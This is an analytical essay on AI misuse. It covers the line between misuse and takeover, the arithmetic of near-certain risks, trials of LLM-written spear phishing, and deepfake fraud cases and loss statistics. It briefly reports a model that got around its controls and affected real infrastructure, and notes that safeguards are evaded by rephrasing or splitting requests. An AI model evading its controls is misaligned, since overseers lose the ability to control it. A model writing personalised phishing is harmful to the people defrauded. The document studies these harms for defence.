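# Misuse of AI: which kinds are near-certain, how likely each is, and how they compare with AI takeover

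## What misuse means and when a risk is near-certain

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that a person, group or state causes by deliberately using an AI system for a harmful act. Most cases are old crimes committed with a new tool. For example, a fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money, or a pupil uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate from her photograph. Other acts would be much rarer and much worse, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Computer break-ins, propaganda and weapons that pick their own targets fall somewhere in between.

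Researchers often compare these risks with AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. Calling misuse certain and takeover speculative confuses whether a misuse happens at all with how much harm it does and how much of that harm is due to AI. A misuse can be certain to happen but do little damage, or it can do great damage that would have happened without AI.

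### Who intends the harm

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) offers the clearest way to separate misuse from accidents and AI takeover. This Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database, which now holds 1,725 risks taken from 74 earlier lists, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it and whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. In misuse, a human causes the harm, and it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. In an accident, the harm is unexpected, whether a human or an AI system causes it. In a takeover, an AI system is the cause, and in most scenarios the loss of human control follows predictably from what the system is trying to do.

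Most real cases are easy to classify. In July 2025 an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) accidentally deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. If a criminal orders an agent to break into a company, that is misuse, however much of the work the agent does alone. An episode that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described in August 2026 is harder to classify. One of its models got around its controls and affected real infrastructure. No person intended that, so it was not misuse, and the model gained no lasting control over anything. The episode is closer to what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. In this case, though, people did regain control. Slattery and colleagues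 put 21% of the risks they coded in an "other" category, because the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and machines.

An officer who uses AI to select a target in war intends the strike and may regard it as lawful. Under the definition used here, the strike still counts as misuse, whether or not it is justified, because the harmful act is intended.

### How the subject took shape

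In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of a field that they said nobody had yet analysed comprehensively. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and judged harm "from the victim's point of view". They left out unintended harms, mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as companies cutting corners on safety to stay ahead of each other.

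They argued that a trained AI system is cheap to run and easy to copy, so more people can carry out a given attack, those who already could can attack more often, and targets that were never worth the trouble become worth attacking. Their standard example was spear phishing, a deceptive message tailored to one recipient to obtain a click, a password or a payment. Writing a good one took skilled research, so criminals had to choose between sending many crude messages and a few convincing ones. The authors expected AI to ease that trade-off. They also expected it to enable attacks that no human could manage unaided, such as steering every drone in a swarm, and to make people more willing to attack, because a person who kills through an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim.

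The publicity made a stronger claim than the report. The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* said the experts forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and drone misuse over the next decade. Brundage and colleagues expected growth if defences failed to keep up, but they warned that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, made the distinction between misuse and takeover familiar to a wider public. He timed his departure from Google, in May 2023, so that he could speak freely. In an interview with PBS, he listed fake news, polarisation, lost jobs and bias before describing "a different risk", that of superintelligent AI taking control from people. Much of the first list is not strictly misuse, since unemployment can happen without anyone intending it. He drew the line more sharply in a later interview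 with Zhao, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, where he called the risks "that come from people misusing AI" more urgent but described his own mission as warning about takeover. "More urgent" refers to timing, and he gave no probability.

Slattery and colleagues divide misuse into three categories. The first covers disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, including censorship and propaganda. The second covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. The third covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, including blackmail, plagiarism and humiliating or sexual imagery. These categories work well enough for classifying risks, but the second is too broad to forecast because it includes both a slightly better piece of malware and a nuclear weapon.

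### Who says that misuse is certain

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has come closest to an official statement of near-certainty. In an assessment that looked two years ahead, it wrote that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". In another, which looked ahead to 2027, it judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and intense intrusions. The wording is deliberate, since British intelligence analysts tie each such phrase to a fixed range of likelihoods. But both statements describe only the direction of a trend. Cyberattacks happen every day without AI, and an "almost certain" increase could be small.

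Other statements are looser. An unnamed member of the expert panel behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called cyberattacks "a permanent fixture of AI-related risks". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November overview from a China-based organisation, lists crime and false information among the risks that have already caused real harm, and treats the likelihood of catastrophe as uncertain. It does not cover military uses.

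None of these people put the probability of misuse in general near 100%, and it is hard to see what such a figure would measure. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry propose a method for judging how likely a given malicious use is. They complain that it is often unclear whether people's worries reflect the true likelihood and severity of misuse.

### What a likelihood needs

A misuse of AI is near-certain when it has a probability close to 1 of happening at least once, at a stated level of harm, within a stated period. The level of harm is a threshold of deaths, money lost or other damage that an event must reach to count. The probability depends on both the threshold and the period. For example, a forecaster can be sure that AI will be used in a cyberattack, since that has already happened many times, and still think it very unlikely that an AI-assisted cyberattack will do more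 than $100 billion of damage by 2030.

Even without a threshold for harm, incident counts are good evidence that low-level misuse recurs, but they do not measure how much damage a typical case does. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks media reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its monitor logged about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference warns that changes in press coverage and collection methods affect these totals, so they do not measure how often incidents occur. The totals also include disputes over automated decisions, which are not necessarily misuse.

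### One success in a million tries

The arithmetic behind near-certainty is short. Suppose each attempt at some misuse succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A scam that rarely works is still near-certain to succeed at least once if it is sent often enough. If someone sends a million messages, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the expected number of successes is ten. The chance that every message fails is about 0.005%, so the chance of at least one success is above 99.99%.

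If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the formula gives a 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%, chance that it happens within five years. It would take 69 years for the disaster to become more likely than not. A single scam message is a thousand times less likely to succeed than the disaster is to happen in a given year, but criminals can send a million messages, so at least one is near-certain to succeed.

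But "at least one" is a very low threshold. The probability of twenty or more successes from the same million messages is about 0.3%.

The formula also assumes independence, meaning that knowing the outcome of one attempt doesn't change the odds for the next. Scam messages often break that assumption. There might be an even chance that a mail filter recognises the template and blocks the whole batch, with each message otherwise working 1 time in 50,000. The average success rate is still 1 in 100,000 and the expected number of successes is still ten, but the chance of at least one is now only about 50%. The risk can also change from year to year. If the yearly risk of the disaster started at 1% and doubled each year as AI improved, the five-year risk would be about 28%, compared with 4.9% if it stayed at 1%. For rare and grave misuses, these assumptions matter more than the formula, because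 nobody has a long run of past attempts from which to estimate p.

### What AI adds, and what takes it away

An attacker may use AI without it making much difference. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. Researchers measure it by giving some people an AI model and others only an internet connection, for example, and comparing how well they do at the same task. The result depends heavily on the baseline. In one experiment with 8,221 participants that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI-written political propaganda shifted opinion by 21.2 percentage points, and real covert propaganda by 23, so a competent propagandist could gain only from lower costs or higher volume, not from greater persuasiveness.

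AI's share is the corresponding measure for totals, and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean the share of the total that involved AI, or the share that would not have happened without AI. Suppose fraudsters steal $100 million in a year, $40 million of it in schemes that used AI, and they would have stolen $30 million of that $40 million even if a human had written the messages. AI's share is 40% in the first sense and 10% in the second. Headlines about AI fraud seldom make clear which sense they use.

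Tractability is how much a risk falls for a given amount of extra effort, and a near-certain risk can be very tractable. In the scam example, a defence that halves the success rate saves half the victims, but it looks worthless if judged by likelihood alone, because the chance of at least one success falls only from above 99.99% to 99.3%.

Safeguards are the measures a model's provider takes to prevent or detect harmful use, such as refusals, filters and account bans. They stop some requests, but Bengio and colleagues found that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the maker's control. Researchers and smaller companies benefit greatly from these models, but a maker cannot recall one after release, users can remove its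 safeguards more easily, and no provider monitors criminals who run it on their own machines.

### How the International AI Safety Report grades the evidence

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is the fullest attempt to grade the evidence. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks (effects of wide adoption, such as lost jobs). They caution that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, and they grade the evidence on malicious use in words rather than probabilities.

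| Malicious use | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal content (scams, blackmail, sexual images) | Harm is well documented | How common and how severe it is |
| Influence and manipulation | AI text changes beliefs in experiments; real-world use is documented but not widespread | Whether it works as well outside the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI | Whether AI has raised the overall scale and severity of attacks |
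| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still stops people |

The kinds of misuse in the first three rows are known to happen. The evidence for the last row is about what models can do, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice.

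Bengio and colleagues also ask how much of the recent trends in attacks AI explains. They think it very likely that AI contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes (AI-made audio, images or video of real people saying or doing what they did not), and likely that it contributed to the persistence of influence operations. For stolen data and passwords, they judge AI's contribution limited and probably secondary to other causes. Their evidence stops before December 2025, and their judgements about cyberattacks have become outdated fastest. They knew of no AI system that had carried out a real attack from start to finish. By November 2026, according to the World Internet Conference, models had conducted multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defenders.

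## Phishing emails written by language models and tested on people

Phishing is easier to study than most misuse because researchers can send harmless phishing emails to real people and count how many click. Their trials show that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can research a stranger and write them a personal email for a few cents. People click on these emails more often than on mass mailings. Researchers know much less about how much extra money criminals make this way.

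### Which steps AI makes cheaper

A spear phishing attack has four steps. First, the attacker gathers public facts about the target, such as an employer, a current project or a colleague's name. Second, the attacker writes a message that fits them. Third, the attacker sends the message from a plausible-looking address, and it has to get past spam filters. Finally, the attacker follows up, for example by collecting a password on a fake login page or by answering the target's questions until they make a payment.

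AI mostly cuts the cost of researching targets and writing the emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves doing both by hand for four targets. Research took about 23 minutes per target and writing took another 10. Their automated tool did both for about four cents. Sending was already cheap. They estimated it at about one cent per email, since attackers have to buy a new web domain when filters start to block one that sends too much. They did not test the follow-up.

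### The 2024 experiment

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered them a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work. They expected targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the emails were phishing.

The researchers split the participants at random into four groups of about 25. The control group got an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until it passed the spam filters. The second group got an email written by human experts that invited them to join a research project. For the third group, the AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, and then composed and sent an email with no human help. The fourth group got emails from the same tool, but a person could correct them before they went out.

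Twelve percent of the control group clicked, compared with 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the fully automated emails, and 56% for the emails with human corrections. The automated research was accurate and useful for 88% of targets. It found the right person but little useful information for 8%, and profiled the wrong person for 4%.

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI now performs on par with human experts, but their experiment only weakly supports this. With 25 people in a group, a measured rate of 54% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each person, so the experiment did not compare the AI with a human who had researched each target. In an earlier test on 112 people, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024),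 emails by OpenAI's GPT-4 got at most 44% of recipients to click, while emails that experts wrote using a psychological method got up to 79%. AI caught up partly because the human score was lower in the later experiment.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) gives the same click rates for the same number of participants, so it is not a replication.

### Larger and more realistic trials

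In 2025 Heiding helped the news agency Reuters test AI-written scams on older people. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that 108 American senior citizens volunteered and about 11% of them clicked. The reporters had used five chatbots to write several dozen emails, then picked nine to send. Five of the nine got clicks: two by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails by ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but International Finance points out that the test was not meant to rank the chatbots. The result shows that AI-written scams can work on older people, but the test included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether AI-written ones work better.

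The best evidence comes from a much larger trial. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Starting with only email addresses, a program searched the web for each one, and language models running on a single graphics card turned the results into a profile and then an email, at a cost of about three cents. Of the recipients of these personalised emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one.

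Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost triples the click rate. I would not rely on that figure.

 The two sets of emails went to different kinds of people. Only staff with some public information online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to staff with none. But the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, and those allow a fairer comparison:

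| Public information about the recipient | Personalised, AI-written | Generic, AI-written | Generic, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Moderate | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with public information, the personalised emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones, rather than 2.7 times. The 1.8 figure is rough because each generic rate in the lower three rows comes from only about 100 people.

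For the people with the most information online, personalisation hardly helped. Czybik and colleagues found that when a profile was long, the models paraphrased more and drifted from the concrete facts. Wrong details can also give an email away. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers. When an email mentioned only the workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When the model also had details of their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. But a third of participants' comments about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. For example, one email asked for lesson plans from somebody who doesn't write them. The participants knew that the emails were fake, so these figures measure stated intentions, not clicks.

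The German trial also included the comparison missing in 2024: a senior researcher spent five minutes researching each of 100 targets and two more writing the email. Of the 99 recipients, 24 clicked, more than twice the AI's rate. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside a large university and found that AI and human writers did about equally well. How AI compares with human writers seems to depend a lot on how much effort the humans make.

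A criminal with current tools would probably do better than the AI's 10%. Czybik and colleagues used small models (3 to 14 billion parameters), and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a side test. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming.

### From clicks to money

A phishing email can get a click without causing a loss. In the German trial, clicking led to a page of safety advice. After a click, a real attacker still needs a password, a payment or a way to run malicious software. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click alone often isn't enough, because security tools check links and block automatic downloads. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports counting leaked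 passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks.

Click rates can also understate the harm. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, when participants did not choose the link, they chose to report the email 37% of the time for the least personal emails and 28% of the time for the most personal. If people behave the same way at work, security teams will get fewer warnings about the attacks that are hardest to spot.

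Whether a message is worth sending depends on its expected profit:

p·v − c

Here p is the chance that the message brings in money, v is how much it brings in, and c is what it costs. In an invented example, if 1% of messages succeed and each success is worth $500, a message brings in $5 on average. A message that costs $10 of labour then loses $5, and one that costs $0.05 earns $4.95. At the same success rate, an attacker who spends $10 per message profits only from targets who would yield more than $1,000, but at $0.05 per message that threshold falls to $5. Brundage and colleagues predicted this wider range of targets in 2018, and it does not require AI to write more convincingly than a human.

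Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate the profit from each phishing email. They used an industry estimate of $136 for the gain from a successful attack. They found no credible figure for how many clicks lead to money, so they borrowed one from ordinary online marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. That makes a click worth about $3.20. On these assumptions, an attacker loses about a dollar on each email written by an expert, even one paid Russian wages, but earns about $1.58 on each automated email. Building the tool would cost about $16,000, so the attacker would break even after roughly 10,000 automated emails.

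These estimates overstate the attacker's profit, because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money and use the 54% click rate from the volunteers. With the 10% click rate from the German university, the profit falls to about 18 cents per email, and the attacker has to send about 90,000 emails to break even. If only 0.6% of clicks led to money, the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues considered, the attacker would lose about six cents per email. The argument that mass personalised phishing is profitable therefore depends largely on a conversion rate taken from legitimate shops.

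### How much phishing AI writes

The best measurement from real mail is in Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Barracuda, which sells email security, worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago to study unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Because nobody can tell for certain whether a machine wrote a given email, the team assumed that humans wrote everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those emails to measure how often their detector wrongly flagged an email as AI-written.

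By April 2025, AI wrote 51% of spam but only 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a targeted fraud that typically asks a senior employee for a transfer. Much spam isn't phishing, so the 51% figure doesn't measure AI's share of phishing. Both figures count all emails that involved AI, including any that people would have sent without it. The figures are more than a year and a half old, and the shares are probably higher now.

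Attackers seemed to use AI mainly to polish their writing. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human ones but were no more urgent, and some were reworded copies of the same message. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor on the team, saw no reason to worry as long as AI-generated spam remains text-based. The data do not show that criminals had adopted the automated research that Heiding and Czybik tested.

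Phishing also worked well before AI. Heiding and colleagues found that reports of phishing to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, and ChatGPT existed for only the last part of that period. If each employee of a large organisation independently has a 4% chance of clicking on a generic email, an attacker who writes to 100 of them already has a 98% chance of at least one click. Raising the click rate to 10% adds less than two percentage points to that. In an organisation with only ten employees, the same increase takes the chance from 34% to 65%. Where one click is enough, as it can be when phishing is the first step of a network intrusion, personalisation makes more difference to small organisations than to large ones.

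Poireault (2026), in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, reports that the security company Proofpoint detected 4.5 times as much phishing in Europe as a year earlier, and 1.5 times as much worldwide. APWG, an industry group that collects phishing reports, found in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) that attempts at wire-transfer fraud by email rose 88% in one quarter, and the average sum sought rose 45% to $61,732. AI may well have contributed, and its fluency in languages other than English would help explain the rise in Europe. But detections also depend on who a company's customers are and what its filters catch, and these totals do not separate AI-written messages from the rest.

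AI has lowered the price of effective phishing, although it did not create the problem and much of the growth may have other causes. An attacker can now get more clicks than a mass mailing would, for a few cents more per message. If the number of messages stays the same, 1.8 times as many clicks could mean close to 1.8 times as many victims.

### Defences that do not depend on spotting a fake

Filters and training are both meant to catch phishing emails before anyone acts on them. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which few offices would tolerate. The German university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails from the trial. Czybik and colleagues describe the evidence on training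 as mixed. Some people will click, so it makes sense to limit the damage a click can do.

Passkeys protect logins against phishing. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key that the user never types or sees. At login, the user's device signs a one-time challenge from the website with that key, but only for the web address where the user set up the passkey. A fake login page has a different address, so it gets nothing useful, however convincing the email was. Codes sent by text message are weaker, because a victim can type the code into the fake page and the attacker can enter it on the real one within seconds.

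Sender authentication works earlier, when the email arrives. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail and a key for checking signatures, and tells receiving servers what to do with messages that fail the checks. This makes it much harder to forge an address at a company's real domain, but a criminal can still register a similar domain and authenticate it correctly. Czybik and colleagues sent their emails from outside domains that looked credible, and Heiding and colleagues also used a domain of their own, so sender authentication would probably have stopped few of the emails in either experiment.

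Neither trial tested passkeys or sender authentication, so neither shows how many losses they would prevent. Passkeys should help because they remove the password that a fake page is built to steal. They offer no protection when a fraudster persuades an accountant to make a transfer. To prevent that, a company needs a rule that staff confirm any new payment details by calling a number they already have.

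Low costs also make attackers hard to deter. In the invented example, a five-cent message stays profitable until its chance of success falls below 1 in 10,000. A defence that cuts the chance from 1% to 0.1% would prevent nine out of ten losses, but the attacker would still profit from sending more. Czybik and colleagues therefore recommend preparing for some attacks to succeed by requiring a second proof of identity for every critical service, giving each account only the access it needs, and dividing the network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

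## Fraud with cloned voices and faces

After a victim clicks on a phishing email, the fraudster still has to persuade them to pay, and a familiar voice or face helps. Voice-cloning software can use recordings of a person to say anything in their voice. Related tools swap one face for another or make a face move in time with speech. Criminals have used such fakes to take about $25 million from a single company. But complaints that mention AI account for only about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI, and most of that money went into fake investments rather than to criminals impersonating bosses or relatives. AI's true share is uncertain because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved.

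### How fraudsters robbed Arup

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, got an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It invited him to a group video call about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported, but he put his doubts aside and joined. Everyone else on the call was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Over a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts (South China Morning Post, *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*), totalling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

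The call was a recording, according to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written answer to a legislator. The fake participants therefore could not have answered questions. Police believe that the fraudsters downloaded public videos of the real finance chief and used AI to imitate the voice. The fraudsters gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment orders by instant message. Police superintendent Baron Chan explained in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that scammers typically say they are very busy and leave at once, so victims never ask for clarification.

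The employee doubted the email but took the call as confirmation, and the fraudsters controlled both. If he had phoned the finance chief on a number from the company directory, he would probably have exposed the fraud before the first transfer. Better network security would not have helped. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said that the criminals had compromised no systems, and he called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering".

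It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the theft. Arup wrote in its annual report that the criminals used fake signatures as well as fake voices and images. Fraudsters also impersonated bosses by email long before they could clone their voices and faces. Still, police said the employee paid because the people on the call looked real, so the video probably mattered.

Arup seems to have recovered little or nothing in the first months. The theft cost the firm £25 million in its 2024 accounts, according to Building's *Accounts show firm has shelled out more than £43m on cost-cutting*, which is more than the stolen HK$200 million was worth at the time (about £20 million). A year later the company described the matter as resolved. Police had announced no arrests almost two years after the theft, according to the law firm Saunders in *Who is liable in a workplace deepfake fraud incident*.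 The loss was about 1% of Arup's yearly revenue, and the firm said its financial stability was unaffected.

The same trick worked again that May, when an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with a fake finance chief and sent almost HK$4 million (about $500,000). Police again suspected that the fake had been made by altering public videos.

In a larger case in 2025, scammers used a deepfake to impersonate somebody the victim knew and redirected transfers of virtual assets worth HK$145 million, or about $19 million. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine* reports that this was the largest fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of the year. It was one of 32,142 cases but accounted for 2.6% of the money lost.

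Cases like these are rare in police records. Hong Kong's police received three reports of deepfake fraud between January and November 2024, according to the Hong Kong government's *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies*. The city recorded more than 43,000 frauds of all kinds in 2025, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong crime drops 5.9pc in 2025*. The records leave out deepfakes that victims never recognised, but they suggest that fraudsters rarely need deepfakes.

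### Scam compounds and their workers

Most of the money goes to gangs that run the same scheme on thousands of people. Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest reported losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losing $7.2 billion to it in 2025.

A scammer makes contact through a text message, an advertisement or a dating app, then moves the conversation to a private messaging service. Over time the victim comes to trust the scammer, or a group of supposed experts, and sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, so the victim invests more, sometimes with borrowed money. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand taxes and fees and then disappear. Some victims later pay a second group that promises to recover the money.

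According to the FBI, organised gangs in South-East Asia run most of these schemes and use trafficked people as forced labour. American investigators are pursuing the leaders of compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The Hong Kong government's *Govt follows up on scam farm cases* (2025) lists 28 reports, received between 2023 and January 2025, of Hong Kong residents being held in South-East Asian countries. Nineteen had returned, and officials believed that eight of the others were in Myanmar and one was in Cambodia.

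AI suits the repetitive part of this work. A language model can translate victims' messages and suggest replies, so workers can talk to people whose language they don't speak. The FBI describes scammers using AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target, along with fake profiles and fake videos of celebrities endorsing investments. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to draw victims across Asia into cryptocurrency investments. They arrested 27 people. The case involved over HK$360 million (about US$46 million), more than the Arup theft.

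AI can also defeat identity checks. Banks and lenders often ask new customers to photograph an identity card and show their face to a camera, and software compares the two. In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine people on suspicion of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for loans. In what appears to be the same case, RTTNews' *Hong Kong-based multinational company loses $25 mln in deepfake scam* describes a group that used eight identity cards to attempt 54 bank account registrations and 90 loan applications. The group fooled facial recognition at least 20 times. The government put the money involved at only HK$200,000 (about $26,000), but a bank account in someone else's name can also be used to receive money stolen in other frauds.

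People still do much of the work of moving that money. In about 725 complaints to the FBI in 2025, scammers sent couriers to collect cash or gold from victims, who lost $312 million in total, or about $430,000 each. Other helpers lend their bank accounts, sometimes without understanding why. The FBI traced $1.3 million that a Missouri home buyer had sent to a fraudster and found that the owner of the receiving account was also a scam victim, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

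The forced labour is evidence that automation had limits in 2025. If chatbots could have run the whole scheme, gangs would have had little reason to traffic and guard workers. Either people were still better at some of the work or the gangs had been slow to change, and whichever was true may not last.

### What the loss figures measure

The FBI counted $20.9 billion in losses from 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. It tagged 22,364 of those complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Payment fraud against businesses, which includes scams where someone impersonates a boss, came to $30 million, so one more theft the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that figure. In "distress" scams, a caller may use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. These calls are among the best-known uses of voice cloning,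 but victims reported losing just over $5 million to them, less than 1% of the AI-related total.

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money and collected details of 472 scams that respondents or others in their households had suffered in 2025. The national estimate uses only respondents who were victims themselves. About 5.8% of respondents were victims, and they lost $4,371 on average, which comes to about $68 billion across 267 million adults.

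A few very large losses dominate that average. The median loss across all the scams in the survey was $500. The 95% confidence interval for the national total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The estimate is still useful because it includes people who never contacted the authorities. It leaves out business losses and counts at most one scam per household.

| | FBI complaints for 2025 | Gallup survey of scams in 2025 |
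|---|---|---|
| Source | People and businesses that filed a complaint | A representative sample of US adults |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | About $68 billion |
| Number of cases | About 1 million complaints | About 15 million victims |
| AI's share of cases | 2.2% | 12% |
| AI's share of losses | 4.3% | No estimate |
| Test for AI | The complaint mentions AI | The respondent answers a question about AI |

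AI's share is 4% of the money in the FBI data and 12% of the scams in the Gallup data. The different measures don't explain the gap, because AI's share of cases in the FBI data is only 2.2%, which is even further from Gallup's figure.

How each organisation asked about AI probably explains more. Gallup asked directly whether the scam included AI or a deepfake. The FBI tags a complaint only if the information in it refers to AI, and a victim may have no reason to mention it. The two sources also cover different crimes. The FBI's million complaints include data breaches, harassment and ransomware, where a cloned face would be of little use. Among investment complaints, those tagged as involving AI make up 6% of the total and 7% of the losses.

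Uneven reporting may also skew the FBI's figures. Gallup found that 13% of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or to federal law enforcement. The figure was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more, so the FBI sees a disproportionate number of scams with large losses. Nobody has good data on whether AI is more common in scams with small losses, such as fake online shops, but if it is, the FBI's figures will understate AI's share of all scams.

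Both sources rely on victims to report whether AI was used. Victims may not notice that a chatbot wrote the messages, or they may blame AI for a scam that a person ran with a script. The FBI suggests that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, because total losses from investment scams are far higher than the losses tagged as involving AI. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most investment scams did not use AI.

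AI scams may take more or less money on average than other scams, so Gallup's 12% does not mean that they took 12% of the $68 billion, or about $8 billion. The Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), but this adds little because the estimate builds on the FBI data. Both its AI figure and its total are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share is still about 4%.

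These figures don't measure how much less people would have lost without AI. The average AI-tagged complaint involves about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, mostly because investment fraud makes up a large share of AI losses. Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 for AI-tagged complaints and $118,500 overall. Even that smaller gap may arise because people who lose more write fuller complaints.

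Reported losses from payment fraud against businesses barely rose as cloning tools became cheap, from $2.9 billion in 2023 to $3.0 billion in 2025. This is rough evidence that cloning bosses' voices and faces has not transformed this kind of fraud, though better defences could have hidden an effect. Investment fraud losses rose from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion over the same period. AI may have contributed, along with more scam compounds, more victims who own cryptocurrency and more complaints.

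Scams can seriously harm victims even when the typical loss is small. In Gallup's survey, 21% of affected households described the scam as a severe financial hardship, and 73% of respondents said it had damaged their mental health or wellbeing.

### Whether people and software can spot a fake

People correctly identify deepfakes only 55–60% of the time, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025). If half the clips in a test are fake, guessing gives 50%. Accuracy varies with the quality of the fakes, whether people know the speaker and whether they expect a fake. An accountant at work is less alert than a volunteer who knows that some of the clips are fake.

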